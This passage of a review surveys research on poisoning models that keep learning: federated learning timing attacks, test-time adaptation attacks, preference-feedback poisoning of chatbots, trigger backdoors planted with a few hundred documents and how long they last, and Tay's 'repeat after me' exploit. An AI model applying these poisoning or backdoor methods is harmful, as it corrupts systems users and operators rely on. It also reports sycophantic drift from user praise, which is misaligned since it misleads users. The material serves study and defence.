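The planning attacker made large alterations at first, then small ones to hold the centres in place. The short-sighted attacker never made the large early alterations, so the honest data kept pulling the centres back.

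Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real datasets, five with a clustering model and five with a classifier. An attacker that planned 80 steps ahead matched the all-knowing attacker in all seven tests where they had enough computing time to plan that far. In the other three, they could plan only 20 steps ahead, and the attack did worse. The short-sighted attacker did little better than no attack in all ten tests.

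Adapting to the model helps an attacker because the same example can have very different effects at different times. The classifier in these tests was a logistic regression, which computes a score for each example and turns it into a probability. Let m be the score in favour of the example's given label. One gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to 1/(1+e^m). If m is 3, the model already gives that label a high probability, and the factor is about 0.05. If m is −3, the factor is about 0.95, so the example has 20 times the effect. Sending the same example repeatedly therefore has less and less effect, but an attacker who watches the model can switch to an example that still changes it substantially.

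The attacker in the experiments could alter every example in the stream, which is a large advantage over a coordinated group. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by having to estimate the data's distribution. But with the discount they used, that limit exceeds the largest possible total cost unless the estimate is within about 1% of the truth, so the experiments are the better evidence.

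### Poisoning early and late in federated learning

Federated learning allows a more direct test of how an attack's timing matters. A server sends the current model to a few devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results to make the next model. Researchers can start or stop an attack at any round and see how much of its effect remains at the end of training.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), 50 simulated devices trained image classifiers for 200 rounds, with five devices taking part in each round. Five of the 50 were malicious and mislabelled one class of image, such as labelling airplanes as birds. When the malicious devices took part only before round 75, the model got worse at recognising that class but recovered quickly once they left. The final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one, though a few runs took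 50 to 100 rounds longer to reach that level.

When the malicious devices took part only from round 75 onwards, the final model depended mainly on which devices were in the last few rounds. If the last round included at least one malicious device, the model recognised a smaller share of the targeted class's images than if it included none. The average difference was 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 24 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

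Such attackers sometimes gain brief periods of high influence by chance. If the server picks five of the 50 devices at random, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious device. Each malicious device is only 2% of all devices but supplies a fifth of the data in any round it joins. Attackers can also improve their odds by choosing when to be available. Google's Gboard keyboard trains only on phones that are plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi, which excludes many honest phones during the day.

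Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Poisoning in the first 120 of 200 rounds did not last, because later clean training repaired the model. Poisoning in the last 60 rounds still affected the final model. Only 10% of the devices were malicious, but each update the server collected had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. These runs therefore show how long a dominant group's effect lasts, but they do not test what a small group can do.

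The two sets of experiments differ on how quickly honest devices repair the damage. In the 2020 tests, accuracy could recover as soon as a round included fewer malicious devices. Wei and colleagues describe the repair as weak, with poisoning still effective for 30 to 50 rounds. Their attack was heavier, which may explain the difference.

Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage of late attacks to catastrophic forgetting, but they also point out that honest updates shrink as the model comes to fit the honest data, while poisoned updates stay about the same size. This difference in size gives late attackers an advantage even if the server weights every round equally.

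### Why later is not always better

Wei and colleagues note that poisoning usually needs several rounds to take effect, so an attack that starts too close to the end achieves little.

The one-parameter model shows how the two requirements fit together. Suppose attackers supply a constant share of the data for a rounds, and b clean rounds follow. With exponential forgetting, the fraction of their maximum effect that remains is

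[1 − (1−η)^a] · (1−η)^b.

The first factor grows with the length of the attack, and the second shrinks with the length of the clean training after it. With an effective window of 40 rounds (η = 0.025), a 200-round run gives the following results.

| Rounds poisoned | Clean rounds afterwards | Fraction of maximum effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 | 80 | 13% |
| Last 60 | 0 | 78% |
| Last 5 | 0 | 12% |

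Attacking in the last five rounds does about as much damage as attacking in the first 120. Attacking throughout would do the most damage, but a group that can attack for only a limited time would do the most by attacking at the end.

In a more recent experiment, poisoning worked best when it began between rounds 100 and 200 of a 500-round training run. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, planted backdoors in a CIFAR-10 classifier by training it to give a chosen label to any image carrying a faint added pattern, called a trigger. The server picked 10 of 100 devices for each round. In the timing test, 30 of the 100 devices were malicious, and the poisoning began between round 1 and round 450 and continued to the end. Hao and colleagues suggest that attacks that began after round 200 left too little time for the model to learn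 the backdoor.

Their design makes that explanation hard to check. The attackers used the current model to create the triggers just before the poisoning began, so changing the starting point changed both the triggers and the length of the attack. In a separate test, the triggers worked 77% of the time on a model that had never been trained on poisoned data, compared with 89% on a poisoned one. Most of their success therefore came from exploiting what the model had learned from honest data rather than from the poisoning. The results are thus weak evidence about how long an attack's effects last.

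### Models that adapt to each batch

Test-time training and related methods usually help a model cope with unfamiliar conditions, such as fog or a noisy camera, but they can shorten the effective window to a single batch of inputs.

Perry attacked an image classifier that was 90.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. Whenever an image arrived, the software rotated it to four angles and took one gradient step to train the model to recognise each angle. Classification used most of the same parameters, so this training was supposed to improve it too. Perry sent the software ordinary training images turned sideways or upside down. It treated each one as upright, so it trained the model on the wrong angles.

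A few dozen such images heavily disrupted the classifier. After about 1,000, its accuracy dropped to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Images of random pixels had no effect, while very noisy photographs and standard adversarial images (ones altered to cause mistakes) did less damage and acted more slowly. But Perry's images made up the entire stream, so the test does not show how many an attacker would need if honest users were also sending images.

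In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested six methods that adapt to batches of 200 images. All six calculate the mean and variance of the network's internal signals from the current batch, then use them to rescale those signals for every image in the batch. Each image can therefore affect the predictions for all the others.

The attacker tried to make the model give a randomly chosen label to another user's unaltered image. The table shows the range of success rates across the six methods.

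| Dataset | 5% of the batch malicious | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% | not listed |

The "C" marks versions of standard image collections with added noise, blur or weather effects. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, ten malicious images were usually enough. The number of honest images the service processed before that batch makes no difference. A 5% share had far less effect on the simple detector, but that detector rejects extreme points, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed any valid image in their main tests. Small changes in the mean and variance can also build up through the layers of a network.

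The main attack used only the recalculated mean and variance, which the model replaces when the next batch arrives. Its effect is large but very brief, so the attacker's inputs have to be in the same batch as the victim's. Wu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the model's original parameters but not its current ones, cannot see other users' images, and cannot send all the poisoned data before adaptation begins. The attacker tracks the changing model by training a copy to reproduce the model's answers. Under these conditions, they found existing adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested, although their attack did more damage than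 previous ones.

The later paper *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) is less reassuring. It kept similar limits on what the attacker knows, and its attack still succeeded around 90% of the time. Earlier targeted attacks tended to push many similar images towards the same wrong label, which an operator might notice. The new attack mainly affects images that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on an object in front of a camera, and keeps the overall mix of predictions close to normal. To prepare it, the attacker simulates many mixed batches and adjusts the malicious images until they work across all of them.

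The attacker in Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments still needs to share a batch with the victim. Their results do not directly contradict those of Su and colleagues, who measured how many extra mistakes the model made on other users' images in general. A model can resist that broad damage and still be vulnerable to an attack on a few marked images.

### Fans who promote a song

All of these attackers wanted a model to make mistakes. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) instead studies fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. The researchers took a public version of a model that the music service Deezer had deployed and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. The model takes the start of a playlist and recommends songs to follow.

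Each member of the simulated group added the song to one playlist. Adding it at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. Placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist worked much better, because the training data contained few other examples of what should follow that song. Larger groups also succeeded by placing it just before a popular song, so that all members targeted similar musical contexts.

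Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the group altered. The table gives average amplification, with the share of test playlists in brackets.

| Group's share of playlists | Random position | After the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 (0%) | 22.8 (0.46%) |
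| 0.1% | 3.4 (0.34%) | 16.4 (1.6%) |
| 0.2% | 4.3 (0.86%) | 10.7 (2.1%) |

At its best, the method achieved an amplification of about 25, and the model recommended the song 40 times as often as an average song equally common in the training data. The song still reached few test playlists, well under 1% for the smallest group in the table.

To find the rarest songs, a group needs to know how often each one appears in the training data, but approximate figures were good enough. A group with 1% of the playlists got more than 85% of the full effect by using public play counts from 2024, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

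The group's campaign did little harm to other users. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have found relevant. The losses were spread across songs of all popularity levels, and group members' own recommendations did not get worse. An operator who looks only for a drop in overall quality could easily miss such a campaign.

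This experiment tests coordination without recency bias. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the model on a fixed collection of playlists. They gave new playlists no extra weight and added no later data that could dilute the group's effect. The order of songs within a playlist mattered, not the order in which users created the playlists.

If a service trained on only the latest tenth of the playlists, a group with 0.02% of the full collection, all of it recent, would have 0.2% of the training data. In the table, the song appears in 0.46% of test playlists at the smaller share and 2.1% at the larger, a less than fivefold increase for ten times the share. The experiment did not test whether a model trained on less data would respond differently.

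## Experiments on language models updated from user feedback and new text

A playlist enters a recommender's training data just as the user made it. Chatbot users usually have less control over the training data, because they only rate answers the model writes. A coordinated group can still influence the model, since the ratings determine which answers the next round of training makes more likely.

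### How a rating changes the model

Preference feedback is users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, such as thumbs up or down, that a company uses to train it. Some companies first train a separate model to predict the ratings, then train the chatbot to give answers that this model rates highly. Other methods train the chatbot directly on the users' ratings.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested two direct methods. Both compare the model in training with a frozen copy from before training began. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

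r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer and π_ref(y|x) is the frozen copy's probability. At the start r is 0, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) works with single ratings. For each answer, training tries to reduce the quantity

1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀)),

where f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and z₀ measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall. Reducing this quantity makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) works with pairs, in which a user preferred answer w to answer l, and reduces −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)). It depends only on the gap between the two answers.

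A user controls the prompt and the rating but not the text of the answer. Hillel and colleagues get around this with prompts that lead the model to give the answer the user wants some of the time and an ordinary answer otherwise. The user then rewards the wanted answer. The effect of training isn't limited to those prompts, so the model may later give the same answer when someone else asks an ordinary question.

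The attack works best when the model is undecided. Suppose the model gives the answer the user wants with probability p. At the start of training, a thumbs up for that answer raises its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), in proportion to 1−p, so it has little effect when p is close to 1. But the user can reward the answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The average gain per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half. When p is 0.01, the gain is about 25 times smaller than that maximum.

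### Teaching false claims through ratings

Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on another 7B model. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of preference data, which represented other users' feedback.

In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The researchers asked the model to choose between a false statement about the animal and a correct one. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also put the target question in the prompts. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could write training examples directly.

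The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed, so an operator who checked only that exam would have missed the attack. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 51% result may mean that the attack removed the model's preference for the right answer without creating much of a preference for the wrong one. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 65% result.

The table gives the results for the standard training set, using KTO unless it says otherwise.

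| What the attacker rewarded | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51–65% | Little change |
| False financial news | 81% | Little change |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |
| Claims about an invented animal, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The false-news attack remained effective when diluted with more ordinary data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The group's share of the data had fallen from 10% to 1% and its number of examples had halved, but its success rate fell by only eight points. However, even the unpoisoned model chose the false news 34% of the time.

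The attack was much less successful when the model had to write its own answer. Hillel and colleagues tried to teach it invented facts and false news with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, and the model kept giving its original answers. It gave false answers only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of cases. Insecure code was easier to teach, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make one existing habit more likely than another.

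Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 51–65%. Their wording also doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the rate before training.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts, possibly because DPO trains relative preferences. Suppose a model would write a particular false sentence once in a million attempts and the matching true sentence once in 10,000. If training swaps those probabilities, the model will prefer the false sentence 100 to 1 in a multiple-choice test but still write it only once in 10,000 attempts.

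None of these experiments tests recency bias. Hillel and colleagues mixed the poisoned and ordinary examples in a single round of training and measured the model afterward. They call the changes persistent, but a service that retrains as often as Cursor does would soon train on other users' feedback, and the experiments do not show how much of the attack's effect would remain.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

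The dilution result agrees with much larger experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, plus a few documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. They aimed to plant a backdoor that made the model output gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

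About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

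These results are consistent with the collective action bound, although they seem to conflict with the earlier mathematics, in which a group's share of the data determined its influence. If no ordinary data contain the signal, the bound guarantees complete success at any share. However, the bound assumes a classifier that learns everything it can from its data, while a real model has to see a pattern a certain number of times before learning it. If learning the pattern is the only obstacle, the number of documents needed should be nearly constant.

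Souly and colleagues also found that concentrating the poisoned examples in a short period of training did not help the attack. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, a group whose data all end up in one batch would waste much of its effort, whereas in the running-average calculation every point in a burst has nearly full weight.

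### How long a backdoor lasts

If new data simply displaced old data, a long history of clean training would not protect a model, and later clean training would repair it quickly. Souly and colleagues tested both predictions on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

The researchers took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches. They trained each one on ten batches of poisoned text, at the same learning rate, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. All three switched reliably after about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. Under a growing average, those four batches would have had four times as much weight at the earliest checkpoint as at the latest. The extra clean training gave no visible protection, as exponential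 forgetting predicts.

Recovery was much slower than exponential forgetting predicts. If four poisoned batches produce 90% of the maximum effect, each batch must replace about 44% of the effect of earlier batches. Four clean batches should then cut the poisoning effect to a tenth, and after 20 only 0.001% should remain.

Souly and colleagues trained the latest checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the rest of the original schedule, almost 1,000 batches. The attack's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as many batches as the one before. The backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. The learning rate was about the same during poisoning and recovery, so smaller steps cannot explain why almost 1,000 clean batches failed to fully undo five poisoned ones.

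Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, but the real trigger kept working. Early poisoning can therefore be harder to detect, because later training removes the accidental activations that might have revealed it.

In other runs, which started from the middle checkpoint, the backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned and clean data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single forgetting rate cannot describe both.

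Data order had more complicated effects in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, and placed the poisoned examples at the start of the training data, at the end, or throughout.

| Position of the poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Most effective |
| End, constant learning rate | About as effective with 100 or more poisoned examples, but ineffective with 20 |
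| End, learning rate falling towards zero | Ineffective |
| Start | Mostly ineffective by the end of training |

The runs with poisoned examples at the start partly support the recency account. Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely, but it took 100,000 examples, about a thousand times the number needed to plant a backdoor.

The result for 20 examples is harder to explain. Twenty poisoned examples at the start had an effect that later fine-tuning did not completely remove, but the same number at the end had almost no effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning had changed the parameters so that the backdoor was harder to learn. Unlike in the Pythia tests, the earlier data offered some protection here.

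The number of steps may also explain why spreading the poison worked best. For every poisoned example, the researchers included a harmful request that lacked the trigger and that the model had to refuse. At 32 examples per batch, 100 poisoned examples and their 100 counterparts fill about six batches if they are grouped together. If the poisoned examples were scattered through a dataset of 10,000, they would appear in roughly 85 batches.

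The learning rate mattered too, but less than the running-average formula predicts. In fine-tuning tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Under exponential forgetting, the number would have risen to about 320.

### When clean data undo the poison

Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean feedback fails to cancel an attack because it is "largely orthogonal" to the poisoned feedback, meaning that the two change the model in mostly unrelated directions. In the linear model from the first section, for example, inputs without the trigger do not change a parameter that responds only to the trigger, no matter how many of them the model processes.

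In a real network, unrelated training still damages a backdoor somewhat through catastrophic forgetting, and weight decay slowly weakens anything that training does not reinforce. Both effects could produce a slow decline like the one in Pythia, but Souly and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary clean text with text that directly contradicts a backdoor. They trained models from three families to respond to eight triggers, for example by switching language or writing in capitals. They then trained each model for 20 more steps of 1,024 samples each.

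Training on about 20,000 samples of ordinary web text left the backdoors intact. In other runs, the researchers inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the samples, or about 200, and followed it with the normal continuation of the text, which removed the backdoor. However, the ordinary text was tested for only twenty steps and might have had more effect over thousands.

Correcting one backdoor sometimes weakened others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German or for a change of letter case also suppressed the trigger for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived training against other triggers. Clean data can therefore sometimes work without containing the exact trigger, but only if they change something the backdoor depends on.

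Souly and colleagues also found that training on examples without the trigger can weaken a backdoor. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that answered in German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and with at least 100 it fell below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

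This also helps explain why the image classifiers in the federated learning experiments recovered faster. When an attacker labelled airplanes as birds, honest devices kept supplying correctly labelled airplanes, so the data in every clean round contradicted the attacker's labels.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German but carried statistical traces of the model that wrote them. Another copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

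Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the number task, so the data do not determine which of them goes with German. Suppose the task produces a signal three times as strong as the name does. The smallest parameters that fit the data then attribute 90% of the effect to the task and 10% to the name. A later question that mentions the name but does not involve numbers gets only the 10%. If the training data also include clean lists, in which the task appears without the name or German, the model attributes the whole effect to the name.

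Clarke and colleagues found the effect with bird names as well as with hidden traces in numbers. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 poisoned examples that paired one user's name with obsolete 19th-century bird names. At most 10% of the model's answers to that user on general topics then had a 19th-century style. When the training data also included 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users, the figure rose to 72%.

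These experiments show that an operator cannot judge a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone. Clean data that closely resemble the poison but lack the trigger may teach the model to produce the poisoned behavior only when the trigger appears. The experiments mixed clean and poisoned data, so they do not show what happens when clean data arrive later.

### Repeating a false fact

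A false claim about a widely discussed subject competes with correct statements of the same fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this competition by continuing the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The new text covered 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, in styles including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one.

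| Share of false passages | Answers that repeated the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for shares of 50–100%, but the detailed results show it only from 90% upwards.)

Here the share of false data mattered a lot, unlike in the backdoor experiments. Every clean passage stated a fact that a false passage denied, so the two kinds of data trained the model toward opposite answers. The model's earlier training also mattered. When half the passages were false, the model gave the false claim in only about 30% of its answers, and some answers did not include it even when every passage was false.

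The training text covered only these facts, so a 10% share means 10% of the text about them. On a live service, a group that supplied 10% of all the text could easily supply most of the text on an obscure subject, and the figures for 90% might then be the better guide.

The models' answer preferences stayed steady for long stretches and then shifted abruptly. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until repetition takes it past a threshold, then rapidly becomes dominant.

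The sudden change may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers recorded only whether the right or the wrong answer had the higher probability. Even if the difference between the two probabilities shrinks steadily, the recorded preference switches all at once when the difference reaches zero. The overall count could jump if many facts reached that point at about the same time. Under either explanation, an operator who records only right and wrong answers may get little warning. Churina and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly a model prefers one answer to another.

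Training on the false claims also made the models score much worse on a test of everyday reasoning, which might alert an operator, but their scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly held steady. When the researchers asked about the same facts in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers but often gave an unclear answer instead of the false one.

Churina and colleagues did not follow the false text with a period of correct text, so their results do not show how quickly honest users could reverse the damage.

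### Learning from real conversations

Researchers have also trained models on what people say to chatbots in ordinary use. Most users never press a rating button, but their next message often shows what they thought of an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Late in long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

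Praise was an unreliable guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for answering a request that it should have refused. A company that rewards whatever users praise could therefore weaken its model's safety training without any organised campaign. Training on the content of users' complaints improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

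Real feedback is also much less clear than the feedback in most experiments. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split users' messages into points and sort them. About 38% of the points did not reliably indicate how a model should change. In a separate analysis, 50% of tasks with real users had fully usable feedback, compared with 97% of tasks with simulated users. Experiments with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how quickly a model learns from ordinary people. They may be a better guide to how it learns from a coordinated group, whose members can make their feedback clear and consistent.

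Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that needs no ratings. After a user replies, the system calculates how probable each word of the model's previous answer would have been if the model had already seen the reply. For word y_i, it computes

A_i = log π(y_i | conversation, reply) − log π(y_i | conversation),

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier words of the answer. Training makes the word more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about a long answer, the extra words get negative values.

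Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, and it improved on all five of their main tests. When a user's reply was unrelated to the previous answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the values of A_i were close to zero. This was shown in only a few examples, but the model also did fairly well with a random sample of unfiltered conversations, improving at following instructions and getting slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

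Robustness to irrelevant replies offers little protection against a coordinated group, which can make its replies relevant. Filtering may increase the group's influence. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that kept only the roughly 3% of original conversations in which users gave some sign of what they thought. If a group produced 1% of all conversations and every one passed such a filter, it would supply about 25% of the filtered data.

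In another of their experiments, a simulated user preferred one style of answer for 250 interactions and then the opposite style, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In a separate test, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and the model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones. In these tests, new feedback displaced old feedback only when the two conflicted. Because the simulated user supplied all the feedback, the results do not show how many people a group would need to have the same effect on a busy service.

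Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit such updates to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time. Their method cannot distinguish well-meant from hostile feedback. They suggest an operator could add principles to the prompt that the model uses to interpret replies, but they did not test this as a defence.

Ordinary users can also push a model in a harmful direction without meaning to, as OpenAI's excessively flattering model suggested in 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users favourably rated conversations that could disempower them, and the paper warns about the incentives that training on these ratings could create. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

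## What happened to Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and what is disputed

Tay is the most famous chatbot that users are supposed to have corrupted, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how it learned. In the experiments above, by contrast, the researchers chose the training rules themselves. Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after release because it had posted racist and sexist messages. Much of the abuse has a simpler explanation than the one in many later accounts, which say that users retrained Tay in that time.

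### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company had designed the chatbot to sound like a 19-year-old American and entertain people aged 18 to 24, and described the project as research into "conversational understanding". Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, with contributions from improvisational comedians. It also reported that Tay would record its conversations and get smarter as people talked to it.

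Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, made the same promise to BuzzFeed News: "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". When the reporter asked how this worked, she said only that it was "part of the special sauce".

Tay quickly gained more than 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review. Over 16 hours, that is about 100 tweets a minute, too many for staff to check before they appeared.

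Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, somebody started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking the mainstream. For almost six hours they sent Tay provocative messages more or less at random. Some of the replies amused them, but Thomas saw no sign that they had poisoned the chatbot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

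Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and then took Tay offline. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and the chatbot repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" until Microsoft took it offline again.

People disagree about how organised the abuse was. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted there was a central plan, since people will post provocative things at a chatbot without one. But users who follow the same posted instructions towards the same goal are coordinated even without a leader. No published account gives a reliable count of how many took part.

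### Microsoft's explanation

In its first statement, Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and linked some of its replies to the fact that it was still learning. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted this statement the day after the launch. In another statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, Microsoft instead blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

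On 25 March, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, published the fullest account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologised and wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering" and tested Tay with varied groups of users. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and admitted that failing to prepare for it was a critical oversight.

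Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) pointed out. He could have meant the repeat command, the learning process or both. He also did not say whether the attack had changed the model, or how many of the 96,000 tweets were offensive.

His description of Tay's learning was just as vague. Through more interaction, he wrote, "we expected to learn more and for the AI to get better". That could describe either a model that trained itself on every message or one that engineers improved by hand after reading the conversations. A spokesperson had told BuzzFeed News that Microsoft would develop Tay "based on what they are seeing as people chat with her", which sounds more like the second.

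Microsoft's clearest official statement that learning was at fault is on an event page summarising a talk by Lili Cheng, whose laboratory was responsible for Tay. The page describes Tay as a chatbot "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls", but does not explain what those capabilities were or how the trolls corrupted them.

Microsoft appears never to have published Tay's learning rule, so explaining the chatbot's behaviour by recency weighting is an inference, even if a plausible one.

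### Four possible mechanisms

A chatbot can produce abusive text in several ways, and only some of them involve learning from users after release.

| Mechanism | Where the abusive text comes from | Can one user's messages affect replies to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating on command | The message the chatbot is answering | No |
| Copying older text | Data collected before release | No |
| Reusing recent phrases | A store to which the system adds users' messages | Yes, while the phrases remain in the store |
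| Updating parameters | Training on users' messages | Yes, until later training reverses the change |

The evidence is strongest that users got Tay to post offensive remarks by telling it to repeat them. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark and Tay declined to comment. The user then told it to repeat the remark, and it did. Many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the article, told NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) that people used the command out of frustration after their questions failed to get bigoted answers. They would have had less need for the command if Tay had been learning quickly from those questions.

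Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who noticed Tay's "repeat after me" command early on, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". In a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to AIML, a 1990s language for writing chatbot rules. ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, had a rule for the same phrase. The similarity makes it likely that a programmer wrote the command as a fixed rule, but it does not prove that Microsoft used ALICE's code, which Thomas could not check.

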